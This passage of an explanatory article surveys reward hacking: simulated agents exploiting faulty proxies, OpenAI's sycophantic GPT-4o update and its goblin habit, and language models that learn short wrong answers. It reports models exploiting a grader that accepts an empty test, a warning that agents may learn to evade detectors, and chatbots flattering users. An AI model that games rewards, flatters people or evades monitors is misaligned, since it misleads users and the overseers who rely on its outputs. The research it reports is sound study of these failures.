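Only one of the four wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five other faults. Nine cases that the researchers built themselves are not enough to establish a rate, but the difference makes sense. An agent that does worse on an underweighted objective still loses some reward, but it loses none if the objective is missing from its reward function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only missing objectives.

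### A car that stops on the ramp

In the merging task, cars from an on-ramp join a highway. Simulated human drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get close to the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of each of its own cars after observing the position and speed of those cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true reward combines short commuting times with gentle acceleration. The faulty proxy replaces commuting time with the average speed of all vehicles, which seems nearly equivalent.

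Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

An invented example shows how stopping a car on the ramp can raise average speed, the proxy, while lengthening the average journey. Twenty cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the ramp car merges, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other twenty drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. Average speed is then (20 × 25 + 0) / 21, or 23.8 metres per second, which is 19 per cent higher than if the car had merged. After five minutes, however, the average journey time is already (20 × 40 + 300) / 21, or 52 seconds, and it keeps growing for as long as the car stands there. The proxy counts the stranded driver only as a speed of zero, however long the delay lasts.

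*Correlated Proxies* later reported scores from this simulator, with commuting time alone as the true reward. A policy imitating human drivers scored −2,280, and one trained on the true reward scored −930. The policy trained on average speed scored −57,380, about 25 times worse than the imitation policy it was meant to improve.

A designer who had compared the two rewards beforehand might have seen nothing wrong. *Correlated Proxies* found that higher speeds went with shorter commutes under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues computed correlations over 30 runs of their own agents, early in training and at the highest proxy reward. Of the proxies they tested, only the speed proxy correlated negatively with its true reward. In other cases, the true reward fell even though the correlation was strongly positive.

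### What more capable agents did

The main measure of capability was the size of the neural network, which Pan and colleagues varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In the harmful cases, larger networks typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The team also checked three other measures:

- In Riverraid they trained for longer. With smooth movement underweighted, the true reward rose at first and then fell, although their summary lists this proxy as harmless.
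- In traffic they let the agent choose its acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed about level and the true reward dropped.
- In the epidemic they tested more of the population, so the agent had better information. The proxy reward again hardly moved, and the true reward declined slightly.

In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size, at which the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, such as stopping on the ramp. The researchers call this a phase transition. Someone who extrapolated from tests of only the smaller networks would have expected the car to merge.

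The epidemic case is more debatable. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, so it did better on health and on the economy. Its true reward was lower only because that reward included the political damage from imposing restrictions while hospitals were still quiet. A health minister might well have preferred the larger network's policy.

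In the diabetes case, the larger network gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward from the perspective of a patient with little money, as the expected cost of treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. At these prices, the larger network's treatment cost more overall. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same simulator with the rewards reversed, so that health is the true reward and cost is the proxy. Training on that proxy lowered the true score from −72,600 under the base policy to −599,000. Researchers can compute either reward in the simulator, but they can't use it to determine which one is the true reward.

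In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded agents for surviving without shooting worked better than its designers had reason to expect. Agents with larger networks flew more skilfully, passed more checkpoints and so scored more points. A few agents also found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

### Detecting and repairing the fault

Because the shifts came without warning, Pan and colleagues tried to detect them without using the true reward. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked, and an unknown policy. As the unknown policy runs, the detector compares the probabilities the two policies give to each action in the same situation, then summarises the differences over the run. A large difference suggests that something has gone wrong.

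The benchmark had 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. One of the authors labelled them by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Even so, no detector worked well on every task. The epidemic task had 42 possible pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. A detector based on the average difference gave the problematic policy the higher score in 45 per cent of them, slightly below chance. Another, based on the range of differences, did so in 88 per cent. But on the traffic task with speed measured only near the merge, the range detector fell to 57 per cent, while the averaging detector scored 75 per cent. A user without the true reward would not know which detector to rely on. Pan and colleagues also warn that if training penalises whatever the detector flags, the agent may learn to evade the detector.

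Detecting a faulty reward does not fix it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested a repair method close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy in the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulators. They kept the proxy and added a learned correction. In each round they trained a policy on the current reward, collected preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy, and adjusted the correction to fit those preferences, mostly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the proxy had overvalued. The resulting policies outperformed the reference policy in every simulator.

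When the researchers trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held up in traffic and in the epidemic. In the diabetes simulator it eventually deteriorated, so the repair there was good enough only up to a certain amount of optimisation. The preferences came from a program that sampled them from the true reward, whereas a human judge would have had to notice the fault first.

### How much a safe reward must say

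Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the effect of capability theoretically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In their model, the designer supplies a proxy objective before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment fully and picks the policy that scores best on the proxy.

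They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by a randomly initialised network knows nothing about its environment or about what people want, and it will probably fall over and lie there. It is useless, but nothing terrible happens. A supremely capable robot that maximises a randomly initialised reward would rearrange the world to suit a meaningless score. The authors call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between these two levels. Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward $r^*$ that a proxy $\hat r$ must carry to keep such an agent above the threshold:

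$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right).$$

Here $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best reward function that contains no information. The divergence $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two biased coins are, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number $p$ is the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and specifying one safe outcome is no use if the agent cannot reach it. The proxy must therefore in effect contain a list of roughly $1/p$ alternatives.

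The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of feedback to collect, but not a prohibitive amount. The authors reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that a single outcome for a coding agent is a full record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. They also suppose that the list would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

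The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. Traffic violates this assumption, since a commute of 51 seconds is about as good as one of 50. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal reward, but the groups must still be independent. Whether grouping helps depends on how often an agent can reach some member of a group. Marklund and colleagues assume in their coding example that all members of a group are attainable in the same environments, in which case grouping does not help.

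Their result supports the 2020 theorem's main conclusion that a fixed proxy becomes dangerous under enough optimisation. It also applies more widely, because it assumes neither a list of attributes nor a shared budget. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a proxy that included every attribute and scored them correctly would be safe. The newer theorem also applies to a proxy that has every term but poor weights, and to a reward model learned from too few human judgements. The older theorem, however, does not need independent rewards, and it covers every incomplete proxy that meets its conditions, whereas the newer one describes an average over possible environments and preferences.

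Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. No matter how few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and limit on optimisation lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are really better than others. The recommender example follows the same pattern, rising to 20 before it declines.

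In the traffic simulator, *Correlated Proxies* trained policies on average speed, with a penalty for straying from the situations and actions typical of human-like driving. The true score was −54,350 with a penalty coefficient of 0.00001. It rose to −1,150 at 0.00004, about half as far below zero as the score for human-like driving, and fell to −1,850 at 0.0002. The range of useful coefficients was wide enough to hit, but the researchers found the best one by looking at the true reward. Under Goldilocks' law, a good limit exists, but the law gives no way to find it without knowing the true reward.

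### From simulators to deployed systems

The simulations show that capable agents can find and exploit such faults. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers looked for cases where it would. Pan and colleagues designed their nine proxies to be wrong, and *Correlated Proxies* tuned its training settings partly to ensure that the unpenalised agents would hack the reward. The networks were also tiny by 2026 standards. The trusted policy for the speed proxy had a single hidden layer of four units. The point at which a sudden shift occurred in such networks does not indicate where one would occur in a large language model.

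The mechanism on the ramp applies to real traffic better than the frequencies do. Stopping merging cars can raise average speed on any real road where highway cars far outnumber them. But real drivers, unlike simulated ones, would complain within minutes of being stuck on the ramp, and the operator would change the reward or switch the system off. This is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, and it works when the damage is visible and builds up more slowly than people check for it. Recommender systems are a harder case because satisfaction is difficult to measure. Pan and colleagues cite YouTube, which overemphasised watch time at the expense of users' satisfaction.

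*Correlated Proxies* includes a test with a language model, which is closer to current products. A small reward model was the proxy and a much larger one was the true reward. Unrestricted training on the small model's scores lowered the language model's score on the larger one from 16.37 to 9.16. The researchers did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they had found that a policy could hack that one too with enough optimisation. Their "true" reward was itself a proxy for human judgement, as it would be in most products.

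Marklund and colleagues state that their theorems apply to any objective that current development methods produce, but they leave to future work the common practice of stopping training early and deploying a model with fixed parameters, which many companies follow. Such a model does not search for the best policy under a reward while people use it, so the theorem about a fully informed optimiser does not directly describe it. The model still keeps what it learned in training, so a car that learned in a simulator to stop on the ramp will still stop there after its parameters are fixed.

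## Two ChatGPT reward failures: flattery in 2025 and goblins in 2026

OpenAI has published accounts of two reward faults that reached ChatGPT, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 an update caused ChatGPT to flatter people. From November 2025 the company noticed its models mentioning goblins in answers that had nothing to do with them. OpenAI was writing about its own mistakes, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to verify what it says. But its accounts cover the whole path from reward to release, including the checks that should have caught the faults.

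### The update of 25 April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update combined supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies, with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These signals measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's published rules for its models, and whether users liked them.

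The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of users, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the model even more sycophantic.

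OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had noticed a problem. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

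A result about training on human feedback helps to explain how an extra signal could have this effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider any trait that a reply either has or lacks. For a given prompt and weak optimisation,

$$\text{change in the trait's share of replies} \approx \beta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $p$ is the trait's share before training, $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, and $\Delta$ is the average reward of replies with the trait minus the average reward of replies without it. The trait spreads if $\Delta$ is positive.

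When the reward is a weighted sum, $\Delta$ is the same weighted sum of the gaps for each signal. Suppose flattering replies score 0.3 lower than others on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on thumbs feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total gap is −0.24 + 0.10 = −0.14, and training reduces flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is −0.18 + 0.20 = 0.02, and flattery grows. These numbers are invented, but they show that changing the weights alone can make one signal outweigh another. Under strong optimisation, the average gaps no longer reliably predict the effect of training, because a few replies with very high scores can dominate.

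OpenAI had given a slightly different diagnosis three days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That is partly a measurement fault. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of a reply when they read it, and advice that pleases them then may look poor a few days later. The later account puts more blame on the combination rule. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a badly measured signal does more damage as its weight grows.

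The incident explains why one version flattered more than its predecessor, but not where flattery comes from in the first place. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results do not contradict OpenAI's diagnosis, because the models were much smaller and used different preference data, but they suggest that removing the thumbs reward would leave a good deal of flattery in place.

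### The checks that passed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a weak check on flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new reward. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on a test that measures approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in another system, where a reward model predicts whether a user will give a reply a "love" reaction. Developers combine this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and also use the reward model to judge proposed changes before release. If that model overvalues flattery, the error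 affects both training and evaluation.

OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), however, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate model too eager to validate users and opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If so, some staff had identified the fault before the launch.

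However, they had no number to compare with the favourable ones, because OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. The improvements in its longer account concern testing, launch decisions and communication. In its shorter statement, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in the reward, but did not say how it would measure that satisfaction.

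Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because the company wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update was in use for less than a week and the restored version for months, so the thumbs reward cannot explain all of these cases, and perhaps not most of them.

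### A reward for nerdiness

ChatGPT later let users choose a personality. The system prompt for one of these, "Nerdy", described a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage that style. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards for metaphors with creatures in them.

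The first sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so OpenAI searched its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175 per cent, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company did not find this alarming. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before, a rise of 175 per cent would still mean fewer than three in 10,000.

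By GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the habit of mentioning goblins was hard to overlook. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports from OpenAI's chart that goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality had risen by 3,881 per cent, or about fortyfold, since GPT-5.2. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere.

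This was first a measurement fault, because the reward for a nerdy style gave extra credit for one mannerism. But the remaining third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. Some were presumably legitimate, as in answers about folklore. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked it during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, even though the reward applied only with the prompt.

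### How the habit left its scope

A language model's state includes the system prompt, so a designer can give a reward only in states that begin with a certain prompt. If the policy were a table with a separate row for every state, changing the Nerdy rows would not affect the others. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely after one prompt can also make them more likely after another. This differs from Pan and colleagues' "scope" errors, in which the proxy measures too small a part of the domain, because OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward exactly where it intended and the behaviour still spread.

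The habit also spread through reused outputs. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some rewarded answers contain creature words, and the model produces such answers more often. Developers then add some of the model's answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, and the model trained on that data becomes more likely to use the words. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the text in its data, so this last step needs neither a reward nor the Nerdy prompt. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

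OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This instruction suppresses the words in Codex but does not change the model's parameters.

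Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread on a small scale. They fine-tuned two open models on answers containing the word "goblin", each time under a single system prompt, and then tested the models under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5 per cent under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, much like Nerdy, the gap was about 62 percentage points, so the habit mostly stayed confined to the training prompt.

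Their explanation is that a model has a default manner that influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out a manner close to this default changes the shared part, while training under a more unusual prompt has a more local effect. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to stay narrower the further the training prompt was from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two base models.

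On this evidence, a single round of training under the Nerdy prompt might have spread the goblin habit little beyond that prompt, but repeated rounds could spread it further. When Zhao and colleagues first trained the goblin habit under the default prompt, habits they later taught under other prompts spread more widely, even habits unrelated to goblins. For sycophancy, the gap shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. OpenAI's reuse of outputs may have had a similar effect by putting goblins into general training data before the next round of personality training. However, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on small models, while the habit in OpenAI's models began with reinforcement learning on large ones.

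The same researchers tested a way to confine a habit to one prompt. While training the model under that prompt, they penalised any change in its answers under the default prompt. With this penalty, goblin mentions under the other prompts fell from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent, and mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. They also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning, on programming problems with a grader that accepts a model's own empty test as a pass. Without the penalty, the model exploited the grader in 49.8 per cent of its answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt tested, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy.

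The penalty could have helped OpenAI if the company had applied it before the first goblins appeared. If applied later, it would have preserved any goblins already in the default answers.

The two incidents need different repairs. If the thumbs reward had too much weight, the designers can lower it and still learn something from users' ratings. Lowering the weight of the Nerdy reward would have produced fewer goblins, but it would also have weakened the Nerdy personality and left the goblins already in the fine-tuning data. The designers had to correct what that reward measured and also remove its effects from places where it had never applied.

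### Comparing answers with and without the word

To find the source of the goblins, OpenAI used Codex to examine answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task and reward signal, it compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers containing neither word. The uplift is the difference between the two averages, so if answers with a goblin average 8 and the others average 6, the uplift is 2. The Nerdy reward stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

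Comparing answers to the same task matters because a request for a fairy tale may lead to both more goblins and higher scores. The audit also depended on having a separate score for each reward signal, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend for spotting bad trade-offs. Total rewards alone could have shown that answers with goblins scored higher, but not which signal was responsible.

The uplift is an estimate of $\Delta$, the gap in Shapira and colleagues' condition. It doesn't establish that the reward favoured the word itself, because answers with goblins may also have been livelier in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the liveliness. This distinction matters for repairing the reward but not for predicting whether goblins will spread, since the condition depends only on average scores. To find out which the reward favoured, one can replace the goblin in an otherwise identical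 answer and score it again.

The audit could begin only because somebody already suspected two words. The LessWrong forum post *the goblins are the paperclips* points out that a text search can find a noun, but most side effects of a reward would be subtler, such as a change in formatting or in how often a model uses its tools. The post also argues that undetected leaks are probably much more common than detected ones. That is plausible, but the goblin case alone provides no estimate of how common they are. Checking every word would not solve the problem either, because good answers differ from bad ones in thousands of harmless ways.

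The same audit for flattery would have needed a way to label each answer as flattering or not. Such labeling is most of a sycophancy test, and OpenAI did not have one in its release process. Some of its staff suspected flattery but had no way to count it, whereas they could count mentions of goblins as soon as somebody thought to do so.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that identifies suspected biases automatically. It takes 50 pairs of answers, generates possible explanations of why a reward model scored one answer in each pair above the other, and tests each by editing the answers and checking whether the scores change as predicted. To count as a possible bias, an explanation must also come from a pair on which the reward model disagrees with a human judge. This filter could miss flattery. If the judges like flattery as much as the users who pressed thumbs-up, they will agree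 with the reward model, and the method will discard the explanation.

### What OpenAI has not published

Neither post-mortem gives the weights. For the 2025 update, OpenAI has not said how many signals it combined, what the primary one measured, or how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. It called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and reported no experiment in which it removed one change at a time and retrained the model. The earlier separate tests cannot fill this gap, because if they did not measure flattery, each change could look beneficial even if one of them caused most of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they give no figures either.

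OpenAI gives more numbers for the goblin failure than for the flattery, but not the ones needed to work out how much of the spread came directly from shared parameters and how much from reused answers. It reports a positive uplift in 76.2 per cent of datasets, but not the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. GPT-5.5's behaviour doesn't separate the two causes either, because its training began before OpenAI had found the faulty reward, so both may have contributed.

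## Rewarding correctness and brevity together

OpenAI's accounts do not establish how much harm the combination rule did, but Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied such rules under controlled conditions in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained language models on hard mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and another of 1 for a reply of fewer than 200 tokens. Neither reward has an obvious fault, and some of the problems have short correct solutions. But when the researchers added the rewards, the models learned to give short wrong answers.

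In one problem, the task is to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, worked through the problem and gave the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. After training on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, it answered 1 in eight tokens, without showing any working.

### Three actions and two rewards

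Li and colleagues explain the failure with a model in which the policy can respond to a single question in three ways. A null action earns neither reward. A short-answer action always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability $\eta$. A correct-answer action is both short and correct with the same probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns no brevity reward and is correct with probability $\rho$. So $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ measures how likely a serious attempt is to succeed.

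With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the actions compare like this:

| Action | Both rewards | Brevity only | Correctness only | Neither | Average sum | Average with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-answer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Correct-answer | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.829 |

The short-answer action has the higher sum because it always earns some reward, while a serious attempt at a correct answer earns none 9 per cent of the time. If the designers value correctness nine times as much as brevity, the last column is their true reward, and the correct-answer action is better by a wide margin. The two rewards are then a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. Li and colleagues reserve the term "multi-reward hacking" for reversals that involve the policy that is best under the proxy, as this one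 does.

Their Theorem 1 covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives a higher score for one success than for none, and gives at least as high a score for two as for one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO training under such a rule ends with the policy always choosing the short-answer action, whatever the starting probabilities.

The proof compares the two actions using the same random draws. With probability $\eta$, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, the short-answer action always earns one reward and the correct-answer action earns one or none, so the short-answer action never earns less. In GRPO, raising an answer's reward while the rest of its group stays the same never lowers its advantage, so the short-answer action has the higher expected advantage at every stage of training.

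The short-answer action can still lose ground for a while before it takes over, because GRPO updates each action in proportion to how often the policy picks it. Li and colleagues started one calculation with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45 for the null, short-answer and correct-answer actions. At first the correct-answer action became more likely and the true reward rose, so a designer who checked early would have seen only improvement. The short-answer action then took over, reaching a probability of 99 per cent after 10,235 updates. Something similar happened when the researchers trained a model with 30 billion parameters using rewards for both correct answers and negative answers. For most of the run, its accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent of what training on correctness alone achieved, and then it fell to 6 per cent of that level.

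### Weights that are safe only on easy questions

The obvious repair is to give brevity less weight. Let correctness have the weight $w_P$ and brevity the weight $w_A$. With probability $\eta$ both actions earn both rewards, so that part cancels. In the remaining cases the short-answer action earns $w_A$ for certain and the correct-answer action earns $w_P$ with probability $\rho$. The correct-answer action is therefore ahead by

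$$(1-\eta)\,(\rho\, w_P - w_A),$$

and it wins only if $\rho\, w_P > w_A$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, $\rho$ must be above one ninth. A question with $\rho = 0.9$ is safe, since 0.81 is far more than 0.1. A question with $\rho = 0.05$ is not, since 0.045 is less than 0.1, and protecting it would take a brevity weight below about 0.048 if the weights add up to 1. Any training set with harder questions needs a smaller weight still.

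When a model can hardly ever solve a question, guessing quickly loses few correct answers. But the model may also learn to guess on questions it could have solved, because behavior learned on one question can spread to others, as references to goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the prompt associated with them. The three-action model cannot show this because it contains only one question.

Under GRPO, making the brevity weight small helps less than the formula suggests. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the weight whenever a group contains no correct answer. For example, if a group of eight answers to a hard question contains seven long wrong ones and one short wrong one, the rewards are 0 and $w_A$, and the short answer lies 2.65 standard deviations above the group's average whether $w_A$ is 0.5 or 0.001. Li and colleagues calculated the effect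 for $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.3$, where the formula gives a maximum brevity weight of 0.3 times the correctness weight. With GRPO, a ratio of 0.21 was low enough if the policy already favoured the correct-answer action, but even 0.001 was too high if the policy started out favouring short answers.

### How the trained models failed

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, 500 training steps and replies of at most 512 tokens. Besides brevity, the researchers tried rewarding negative final answers. Only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative solution, so this reward imitates a loophole in a grader. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

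| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| 1 only if both succeed | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |

The untrained models scored low at least partly because they ran out of tokens. Their replies averaged 479 and 497 tokens, close to the limit. This is why the larger model, once trained on the equal sum, could score higher with nine-token guesses than it had before training.

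Weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers protected the larger model but failed completely on the smaller one, which gave negative answers 99.9 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that a safe weight depends on ability, because training on correctness alone brought the larger model to 50 per cent accuracy on a single attempt and the smaller one to 31 per cent. But the formula would not have predicted the result from the models' accuracy before training. Both were right less than 7 per cent of the time, below the threshold of one ninth, and the larger model was slightly less accurate. The same weights failed on both models when the second reward was for brevity.

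The reported scores also show that the weighted sum and the equal sum failed for different reasons. The larger model trained for correctness and brevity with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 ended up with an accuracy of 0.200 and was always brief, so its reward was 0.9 × 0.200 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The model trained on correctness alone had an accuracy of 0.503 and was brief 19.9 per cent of the time, which would give it a reward of 0.47 under the same weights. Training with the weighted sum therefore produced a policy that scored poorly even on its own reward, so this collapse does not meet Li and colleagues' definition of multi-reward hacking. Under the equal sum, the combination rule itself is at fault, because it gives the guessing model a reward of 1.21 and the correctness-only model 0.70.

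Another baseline adjusted the brevity weight so that at least half of the replies would be short. Once the models exceeded that rate, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps. Only correctness counted from then on, yet both models still ended with nine-token answers. This suggests that training gets stuck because a model that has stopped writing out solutions produces few worked answers for the correctness reward to reinforce.

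### Normalising each reward separately

Some researchers trace such failures to the scale of the rewards. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that when two rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation of each with GRPO's advantage equals its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. If the standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the steadier reward. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding:

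$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the score of answer $i$ on reward $k$. Both correlations then become 0.71.

The method did well in translation, where the two rewards were an automatic accuracy score and a readability score. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained with ordinary GRPO to translate into Japanese, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It sometimes replied in English, which scored as readable because it contains no difficult Japanese words. With MO-GRPO, the two scores ended at 0.69 and 0.66. A language model judge preferred the MO-GRPO translations to those of the untrained model 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.6 per cent for the GRPO translations.

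But the readability score was badly measured, and fixing it removed most of the difference between the methods. In translation into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 per cent for MO-GRPO. After the researchers penalised other languages, these shares were 1.2 and 0.6 per cent respectively, and the judge's preference rates were 71.5 and 74.0 per cent. Ichihara and colleagues also warn against giving objectives equal influence when one matters more than another, as safety matters more than style.

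Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, also standardises each reward within the group, then rescales the totals across the whole training batch. In the earlier example of two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, an answer that passes both now gets an advantage of 1.4142, twice that of an answer that passes one. The researchers tested GDPO on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, an American competition, DeepSeek-R1-7B reached 53.1 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 50.2 per cent with GRPO, and almost all replies kept to the limit. Before this training, the model scored 55.4 per cent, but 85.6 per cent of its replies were too long. Halving the weight on length changed little with either method, because learning to keep replies short was so much easier than learning mathematics.

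Giving two rewards equal influence does not prevent the easier one from taking over, and can make that more likely. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, six are long and correct, one is long and wrong, and one is short and wrong. Under the plain sum, the short wrong answer and the six correct ones all score 1 and get the same advantage. Under MO-GRPO, the short answer loses 1.73 for being wrong but gains 2.65 for being the only short one, so its advantage is 0.91. Each correct answer gains 0.58 for being correct and loses 0.38 for being long, so its advantage is 0.20. The short wrong answer gets more than four times the advantage of a correct one because short answers are rare in the group.

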